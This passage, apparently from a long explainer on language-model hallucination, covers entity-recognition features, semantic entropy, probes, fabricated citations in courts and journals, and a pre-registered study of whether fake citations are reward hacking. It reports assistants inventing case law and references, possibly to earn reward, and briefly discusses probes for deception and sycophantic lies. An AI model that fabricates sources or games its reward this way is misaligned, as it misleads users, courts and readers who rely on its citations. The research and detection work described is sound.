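| Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Claude hallucinates, more so as the change grows |
| Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | Claude eventually declines |
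| Jordan | Weaken "known answer" | Claude sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | Claude still does not decline |

The Karpathy result seems the most informative because the researchers stopped a false answer that Claude had given without any interference. The last result goes against the account. If "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" features, strengthening them should have made Claude decline, but it didn't. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They add that their method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. So the study shows that a familiar name can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku into a false answer, but not how many of its false answers arise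 this way.

### Recognition in other models

The evidence is stronger because another group had already found similar signals in different models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders, a related tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked the model for facts about each. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore record what the model could recall, not whether the person or song exists.

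The researchers then looked for directions that were active on almost all names in one group and almost none in the other, across all four types. The clearest were in the middle layers. One was a "known" direction, active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another was an "unknown" direction, active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" directions were active more often and the "known" ones less often, as expected.

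The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found in the base model also affected the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest Gemma model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, so they may not be as strong in today's much larger systems.

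Recognising names seems to help a base model retrieve facts, even though the model still guesses "Pickleball" for a stranger. The evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues' work on attention, the part of a model that moves information between positions in the text. When a model recalls a fact, some of its later components read attributes off the name and copy them to the place where the answer begins. These components attend more to known names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention even when the name was known. Post-training then also connects this recognition to refusals.

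Recognition is also a matter of degree. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a component that separates obscure real names from common ones with an AUC of 0.993, meaning that a randomly chosen name from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen name from the other 99.3% of the time. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that do not exist, found that models treat them much like rare real ones. This makes sense if the signal measures how much the model has learned about something, which would make it a poor guide to whether the thing exists.

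Familiarity with the name can't be the whole explanation, because the kind of question matters too. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about invented people and things. The questions covered 15 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, and the models made up answers far more often for some relations than for others. They tended to do so more often when the relation was more "linear" (correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84). A relation is linear to the extent that a single fixed linear transformation turns the model's representation of a subject into that of the right answer. Such a transformation yields some answer even for a subject the model has never encountered. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence for the mechanism they propose, but the results suggest that a model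 may be more likely to invent an answer when it has an easy way to produce one.

### Semantic entropy

Reading features requires access to a model's internals, but a user who has only the output can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, which was a sign that its answers were unreliable.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D.

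Comparing the answers word for word would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but agree as answers. The method therefore groups answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and two answers belong to the same group only if the implication holds in both directions. If $p_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

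$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

This is the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Suppose ten answers to the sotorasib question fall into three groups, with four for G12C, three for G12D and three for some other variant. The entropy is

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09$$

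The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33 nats, and ten different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A system can withhold its answer or warn the user whenever the entropy exceeds some limit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models of the time, including LLaMA 2. Its average AUC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.79. Entropy without the grouping scored 0.69, and asking the model to judge its own answer scored 0.70. The method needs no labelled examples, but it needs ten answers to each question and many comparisons between them. The grouping can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method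 counted them as different meanings and reported a confabulation where there was none.

Long texts take more work to check, since two biographies of the same person may cover different things. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The claim was suspect if the new answers disagreed with it or with each other.

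The formula contains no term for whether an answer is true. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0 whether they are true or false. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not cover errors a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception. How much this matters depends on the questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all sampled answers agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average (0.115, against 0.060 for correct ones), but the two distributions overlapped too much for the difference to be useful.

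### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one token, the probe learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe can in principle detect an error that the model repeats every time, if the activations differ from those for a true answer. *The Confidence Manifold* found AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the same benchmark where semantic entropy scored 0.58.

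*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduces probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. The researchers prompted models for long answers full of specific details, then had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each detail on the web and label it as supported or not. The probe learned to predict those labels from activations near the end of the network. Because the model computes these activations anyway, the check adds almost no computation. The researchers also trained a stronger version with adapters, small additions to the model's weights.

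The next table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the share of errors that the version with adapters catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy (AUC) | Simple probe (AUC) | Probe with adapters (AUC) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
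| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Even with an AUC of 0.90, more than half of the probe's warnings could be false. Suppose a set of long answers contains 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 are invented. The probe would catch about 72 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 correct ones. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers planted known mistakes in Wikipedia passages, their labelling process found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

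The probes worked well on medical prompts, a subject they had not been trained on, but less well when the form of the text changed. A probe trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than one trained on long answers, and more trivia examples did not close the gap. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in 2024, when a simple probe they used for comparison lost accuracy on question sets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

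Probes for invented names can also miss errors that contain no invented name. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements connect real things wrongly. In Claude's answer about Karpathy, for example, the man and the ImageNet paper are both real, and only the claim of authorship is false. Obeso and colleagues' labels sometimes covered whole phrases and so included some of these errors, but their method doesn't target them.

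### The probe results of 2026

Some scores published in 2026 are much higher. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA. These scores come from each model's best-scoring layer, which inflates them somewhat. A near-perfect score may also mean that the task is easier than it looks. If a benchmark's false answers differ from its true ones in length or style, a probe can score well by detecting those differences.

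*PARALLAX* (2026) tried to separate real detection from such artefacts of how benchmarks are made. Five published methods that read internal states, including one that predicts semantic entropy from activations, did little better than chance when re-tested. Only two, SAPLMA and DRIFT, were consistently better. DRIFT reached an AUC of 0.73 on TruthfulQA, and 0.81 with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. These figures seem a better guide than 0.997 to what probes can do on misconceptions.

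Researchers also disagree about whether probes beat the model's ordinary output probabilities. *PARALLAX* found those probabilities almost useless, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.51 on two benchmarks. But in *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that confidence in the output detected errors better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. The kind of text probably explains some of the conflict. In the tests by Obeso and colleagues, a measure of the spread of next-token probabilities slightly outperformed the simple probe on short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B (0.94 to 0.92) but did much worse on long answers (0.74 to 0.85). Roy and colleagues also point out that probes can give a warning before the model has produced a single token.

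It is doubtful that a successful probe reads a model's own record of whether it knows something, because Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could also detect invented details in text written by another. Its AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it achieved on its own model's text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) relies entirely on this kind of detection, running finished text through a second model and reading that model's activations. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, its probe reached an AUC of 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 as an average over tasks. The pooled figure is higher partly because hallucination is more common in some tasks than in others, so recognising the task helps the probe. For two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, the probe did much worse at its standard threshold, with an F1 score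 (which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct) of about 0.40.

The observing model has no access to what the writing model had learned, so it can only find the text implausible, or inconsistent with its own knowledge or with the document. This helps anyone who wants to check a closed commercial model's output with an open model. But a high score therefore doesn't show that a model recognises its own ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues give better evidence of such recognition, because they sorted names by what the same model could recall and then changed its behaviour by changing the signal.

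Research on lying also suggests that a probe may not detect what it was trained to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes trained to detect deception using examples in which the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive. The probes could still tell the instructions apart when the model's response was replaced with text that made no claim, so a high score didn't show that they were detecting lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

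### Having a signal and using it

A model can contain a usable signal and still give an answer that contradicts it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure that it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for names it could recall nothing about, which typically activate the "unknown" direction. Strengthening the "known" direction pushed it only slightly further towards "Yes", so the signal seems to have less influence on what the model reports about itself than on whether it declines a question. A user who asks "Are you sure?" therefore can't rely on the answer to match what a probe would find.

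A program outside the model can act on the signal instead. Obeso and colleagues ran a probe on Llama 3.3 70B as it answered questions from SimpleQA, and replaced the answer with an admission of ignorance as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucination by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers call impractical for real use.

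Another approach is to push the activations in the direction the probe found. Roy and colleagues tried this and corrected no hallucinations in any of their seven models. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found that the direction that detected hallucination was different from the one that controlled it, which may explain the failure. For formatting behaviour, such as whether the model wraps its output in code markers, a single direction did both.

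These failures are consistent with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who used the same kind of method to turn their models' answers into refusals. Refusing only requires a model to withhold an answer, but correcting a false answer requires the true one. If the model never learned Kalai's birthday, no change to its activations will reveal it. A system can use a signal of ignorance to decide when to abstain or run a search. Training can also build abstention into the model itself.

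### Are language models indifferent to truth?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that false statements by programs like ChatGPT are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations. They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it. They reason that these programs cannot be concerned with truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact without any such concern. The argument also applies to true output, since Frankfurt holds that bullshit need not be false. Hicks and colleagues think the word matters because descriptions of a technology shape how the public and policymakers understand it.

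The bare continuation about Michael Batkin fits this description well. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting a likely next word, and "Pickleball" is a likely kind of word whether or not Batkin plays it. The description fits the assistant less well. The assistant declined to answer, and its response depended on whether it had learned anything about the name. Lindsey and colleagues could reverse the outcome by changing the features that carry this information. If "indifferent" means that nothing in the system distinguishes a supported answer from an unsupported one, this model is not indifferent.

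Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model can have a "can't answer" feature without caring about the truth, just as a thermometer can measure temperature without caring about it. That seems right, but it limits what their argument can establish. The thermometer's reading still depends on the temperature, and a person deciding whether to rely on it needs to know how closely. Similarly, a system might track the truth in Nozick's sense without any concern for it, and a sincere person might fail to track it. So even if both premises are true, we can't infer from them how often the output is wrong or whether we can detect the errors.

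The reply *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the concept doesn't apply at all, because Frankfurt was describing agents and a language model isn't one. It favors examining how these systems are built, and argues that the danger is that they imitate expertise without logical grounding. Frankfurt's own definition partly supports this objection. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about what he is up to, and it is hard to see what a program that predicts words would be trying to hide. Hicks and colleagues can avoid this difficulty by relying only on the lack of concern for truth, but "bullshit" then means something weaker than it did for Frankfurt.

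The conclusion that models are indifferent to truth fits the evidence best where a model has a signal and its answer goes against it. Gemma 2 tended to claim that it knew names about which it could recall nothing. Claude's features responded to how familiar Karpathy's name was, which is different from knowing a paper of his to cite. Familiarity and truth usually go together, because models mostly learn true things about the people they have read most about, but a familiar name doesn't make an answer about a little-known fact true. The claim of indifference is therefore too strong for the assistants that these researchers studied, but a weaker version is still supported. Whether such a model answers depends partly on familiarity, and no one has shown that it also checks whether the particular answer is true.

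## Citations to cases and papers that do not exist

The ImageNet paper that Claude credited to Andrej Karpathy is real, but language models also cite papers and court decisions that do not exist. People have put these citations into court filings, journal articles and official reports.

References are easy to invent because their form is regular. A US lawyer might cite *United States v. Farris*, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026). This opinion starts on page 920 of volume 171 of the Federal Reporter's fourth series, and the brackets give the court and the year. A model trained on many such citations can write a new one with likely parties, a volume number that suits the year and a court that hears that kind of dispute. But whether an opinion by that name starts on that page cannot be worked out from these patterns, so the model must have memorised it or must look it up. In 1,000 volumes of 1,000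 pages, there are a million pages on which an opinion could start, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

The fake references that auditors found in medical journals matched the topic of the paper, followed the correct format and named real researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found that invented references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent. We would expect this if models fill in author names that are common in their training text.

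In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because it cited papers that do not exist. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that the commentary's authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references did not turn up in public databases. A PubMed ID does not indicate a paper's title or authors, so a program that does not look it up can only produce something that resembles a reference. The authors hadn't checked the results before submitting.

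Checking citations once may not be enough. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, says in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) that he used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the citations because he knew that chatbots hallucinate. A journal editor then queried a reference that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed. A chatbot usually polishes a text by writing it out again, so it can change parts that the user has already checked.

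### Counts from courts and journals

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions from around the world, mainly those in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It doesn't try to count fake citations that no court discussed. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

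The growth may have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But part of the fall may disappear as he adds more decisions. Subtracting the quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025. If he found that many older decisions later, the recent quarters are probably incomplete too.

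Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by the end of October. Nobody can calculate a rate from these figures, because the number of filings that contain AI-written text is unknown.

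Topaz led two audits that measured how often journal papers cite work that does not exist. The first covered medical papers and was published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The second covered papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing, and was published in PNAS in October. The table combines figures from The Decoder, from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and from Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

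| | Medicine | Science and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million | 500,000 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 21.6 million |
| Flagged as fabricated | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | 1,135 in 619 papers |
| Papers affected, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Papers affected, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

The rate in science and engineering ranged from 4.3 per 10,000 papers in chemistry to 25.6 in physics. Twenty-seven papers accounted for more than a third of the flagged references. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated, so the total includes some false alarms. It also misses some fabricated references, because the researchers checked only those with a DOI, the standard digital identifier for a publication.

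Neither audit shows that a chatbot wrote the references. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) notes that some could be the authors' own mistakes, and the medical audit also found signs of paper mills, which sell fake papers. The timing only roughly fits chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the rate in the medical audit stayed flat through 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. The auditors point out that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, which explains about half a year of the delay. Gradual adoption by researchers would have to explain the rest.

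Yin audited 111 million references in journal articles and preprints (papers posted before peer review) and reached a much larger figure, conservatively estimating 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Including preprints doesn't seem to explain the difference, since another study by Topaz's team found that fabricated references were only about twice as common in medical preprints as in peer-reviewed articles. Differences in the rules for deciding that a reference does not exist probably matter more. The audits consistently show a sharp rise in the rate, but the true number of fakes is still very uncertain.

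Consultants and governments have made the same mistake. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI hallucinations filled a publication by KPMG, one of the largest accounting and consulting firms. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. Errors in such documents may be harder to catch than those in court filings, where the other side has a strong reason to look up every citation.

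### The NCOSE case

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, represented a woman known as JD2 in a lawsuit against Nevada brothels. The judge dismissed claims, and her lawyers asked him to reconsider. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, is openly hostile to the group, but he quotes at length from Judge Andrew Gordon's order on what followed.

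The errors seem to have begun with a local lawyer, Guinasso, who used AI. Bistro, one of the defendants, objected that some cases cited in the motion did not support its claims, some quotations did not exist as cited, and some sources did not exist at all. JD2's lawyers did not withdraw or correct the motion, but dismissed the objections as quibbling and filed a reply that contained misquotations, which Bistro also pointed out. About a month later, JD2's lawyers filed corrections, including an amended motion written by Hirsch, an NCOSE attorney.

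The amended motion still cited *Cross*, a case that does not exist, and a real case, *Marcum*, for a point that *Marcum* doesn't address. (According to Masnick's headline, the corrected brief had "more fake cases", but only one appears in the passages he quotes.) The motion used both citations to support a central argument, that under Nevada law a contract obtained by a threat is void rather than voidable. A void contract never had any legal force, while a voidable one remains in force until the victim cancels it. At the hearing, Hirsch said that the argument could survive without the two cases. JD2's new local lawyer then admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support it.

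Deleting *Cross* would therefore not have fixed the motion. The two citations made a claim with no known support look like established law, and that claim would still have been in the motion. A federal judge in Oregon made the same point in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where lawyers had removed fake cases but kept the statements of law that went with them. Vaquill reports that the judge called this a cover-up.

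Guinasso accepted responsibility and asked to bear any sanctions alone, but Judge Gordon refused. Six NCOSE attorneys on the case were supposed to double-check Guinasso's citations, but they had not read the brief in which Bistro listed the errors. The judge struck the filings, denied the request to reconsider and ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay Bistro's reasonable legal fees.

### An experiment with 900 questions

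Models still readily invent references when people ask for them. In a preprint from September 2026, Topaz's team reported that 26 models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked for. This may be because the models lack the knowledge, or because post-training has favoured answers that look well sourced, much as right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. An assistant that produced fake references because they earned a higher reward would be reward hacking.

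Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. The study was pre-registered, which means that Naboulsi published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It used 900 questions, split evenly between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Each field had 100 questions of each of these kinds:

- *Known* questions ask for works that exist and that many others cite.
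- *Obscure* questions ask for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.
- *Unanswerable* questions ask for works that do not exist, so any citation offered in reply is an invention.

The models came from three open families, two based on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and one on OLMo 2 (13 billion). Naboulsi tested each family's base model and the model after each of three post-training stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second uses preferences between answers, and the third produces the released assistant. With four versions of the prompt, the twelve models gave 43,200 answers.

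A program searched five databases for each citation. A language model with web search then reviewed the citations the program had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation, and an answer with no citations counted as clean.

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. Base models rarely cite anything, so their low figure doesn't show that they are careful. The OLMo base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished assistant.

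The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. A neutral prompt contained just the question, while another also asked for at least two academic citations.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Asks for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
| Change | −8.3 points | +39.5 points |

The 47.8-point difference between the two changes is the interaction Naboulsi had predicted, and it appeared in all three fields. When Naboulsi added three more models, the interaction was still 41.5 points. Post-trained models still fabricated more when asked for citations, but so did one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, so the fall in base models did not hold for all of them.

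Post-trained models fabricate citations more often when asked for them, and answer length can't alone explain the increase. To test whether longer answers left more room for fakes, Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. The models fabricated citations in 45.5% of those answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when asked for citations.

But this control does not equalise the number of citations. Suppose each citation has a 45% chance of being fake, independently of the others. An answer with two citations then has a 70% chance of containing at least one fake ($1 - 0.55^2$), compared with 45% for an answer with one, even though the chance per citation is the same. In the set of fifteen models, the odds ratio for the interaction fell from 6.75 to 2.28 when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, where 1 would mean no effect. Much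 of the effect therefore seems to come from assistants citing more. A user who asks for five sources still faces a higher risk of getting a fake, because each additional citation could be one.

### Why reward hacking remains unproven

Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure questions, where models would seem most likely to invent a reference. This prediction failed. With twelve models, fabrication rose slightly more on obscure questions than on known ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With fifteen, the estimated increase was slightly larger on known questions. The original plan called for 23 models. At the usual significance threshold, the test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size with twelve models and an 83% chance with fifteen, so the second result is more informative.

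The failed prediction weakens the reward hacking explanation but doesn't refute it. An evaluator who never checks references would reward them on known, obscure and unanswerable questions alike, which could produce the broad rise that Naboulsi found.

Naboulsi trained a simple preference model to test whether a careless evaluator would favour the assistants. The model used four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the finished OLMo assistant's answer to the base model's in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. When Naboulsi compared only answers with equal numbers of citations, the preference nearly vanished, at 51.6%, so the model was rewarding quantity. This shows that a crude reward could encourage fake citations, but not that the rewards used to train these assistants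 did so.

Naboulsi also acknowledges a simpler explanation. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model told to cite two sources when it can't look anything up will invent some. The timing supports this explanation, since most of the rise had already occurred after supervised fine-tuning, which relies on imitation rather than reward. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high at that stage and 17 times as high after training on preferences, with no further increase by the end of training. Rewards could still have had an indirect effect if they helped determine which example answers the developers used. To settle the question, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example with and without a check that each cited work exists.

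The measurements are also rough. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test the judge, so no one else checked the difficult ones. In a sample of 150 citations, the automated process caught 78% of the fakes, and its most common mistake was marking a real citation as fake.

The share of citations that the judge labeled fabricated also rose during the study, from 37% of the first 16,500 to 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of citations hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this drift affected some training stages more than others, so it probably doesn't explain the rise in fabrication with post-training. But the study's fabrication rates are less reliable than the differences between them. The study also covers only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the much larger commercial systems of 2026.

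In the smallest assistant, a probe trained on the model's activations for general true and false statements did no better than chance at separating fake citations from real ones. A probe trained on citations reached an AUC of 0.89 on questions it had not seen. These results don't support the idea of a general truth signal that also covers citations, but a specialised detector might work.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

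An assistant is less likely to invent a source if it has real ones in front of it. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, provides them in four steps:

1. The developer splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and searches for the passages closest to it.
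3. The system adds the best matches, perhaps ten passages, to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from the longer prompt and cites the passages.

A common measure of closeness in the second step is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding $q$ and the passage's embedding $d$:

$$\mathrm{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems combine this measure with an ordinary keyword search.

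Retrieval adds documents to the prompt, but the model still writes one probable token after another. Suppose a lawyer asks a system with retrieval whether a contract signed under threat is void in Nevada. The search may find the wrong document, such as a case from California or one that a higher court has since overturned, because it matches passages by topic rather than legal authority. If the search finds nothing that answers the question, the model may make an unsupported claim from memory and attach the nearest citation to it. Even with the right case in the prompt, the model may misdescribe it, for example by saying that the judges accepted an argument they rejected.

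These failures need different remedies. Better search helps a system find the right document but doesn't stop it from misreading that document. Editing the retrieved passage and checking whether the answer changes can reveal that a claim came from memory, but not that a higher court has overturned the cited case.

In the best-known measurement of such tools, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research products with retrieval hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites the 2025 version, but the researchers first posted their results on 30 May 2024, so the products they tested are more than two years old. The figures also include more than invented cases, since a tool can hallucinate by misdescribing a real one.

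Newer evidence shows that the problem persists but doesn't provide a comparable rate. In *Farris*, the 2026 decision cited above, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product of the legal publisher Westlaw, and the court warned that tools from trusted legal companies still carry a risk of errors. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the US entries involving lawyers name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of these name a product sold to lawyers. Ordinary web searches can also produce fake citations. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

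Invented cases may also be giving way to errors that are harder to notice because the cited cases can all be real. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments, or conceded points that the client did not need to give up.

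### Checking that a source exists

Whether a source exists is the easiest thing to check. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers a free search that finds the case a citation points to. Its service for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Topaz recommends that journals run a similar check when an author submits a paper, and Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that many publishers now use software for this.

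False alarms are the main difficulty in checking references on a large scale. The PNAS audit flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references. If its program had wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000, it would have raised about 2,160 false alarms, nearly twice the number it flagged. Topaz said the hardest part of the medical audit was distinguishing invented references from typing errors and shortened titles. A journal that checks one paper at a time can ask the author for a copy of any source it cannot find.

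A match in a database can be misleading too. Naboulsi checked by hand 20 citations that the database program had accepted as real and found that 8 were fabricated. This can happen when an identifier belongs to a real paper other than the one the citation describes. A useful check must therefore confirm that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same paper.

### Checking that it supports the claim

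Even a perfect check that cited cases exist would miss many errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The check would therefore catch only about half of them. In the NCOSE motion, it would have caught *Cross* but not *Marcum*.

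Software can search an opinion for a quotation, and commercial services called citators show whether later courts have overturned a decision. Checking whether a case supports a particular claim is harder to automate, and Hicks recommends reading the case carefully. A language model could help by finding the relevant passage, but its conclusion would need checking too. In Naboulsi's study, the judge could mark a citation as a real work that did not support the claim, but it never did. That is hard to believe, given tens of thousands of citations from models that invent references so often.

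Careful reading takes time, so it makes sense to check first that every source exists and then read the ones the argument depends on. Users can also avoid asking for a fixed number of references. When Naboulsi's prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

### Sanctions on the people who file

Sanctions give people a reason to do this checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, two lawyers received a $5,000 penalty for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. In Vaquill's data, the median payment in US cases involving lawyers is $3,000, and the largest is about $110,000, in *Couvrette*. These amounts include awards of legal fees as well as fines. Legal Reader notes that courts have been inconsistent, responding to similar errors with anything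 from a warning to suspension.

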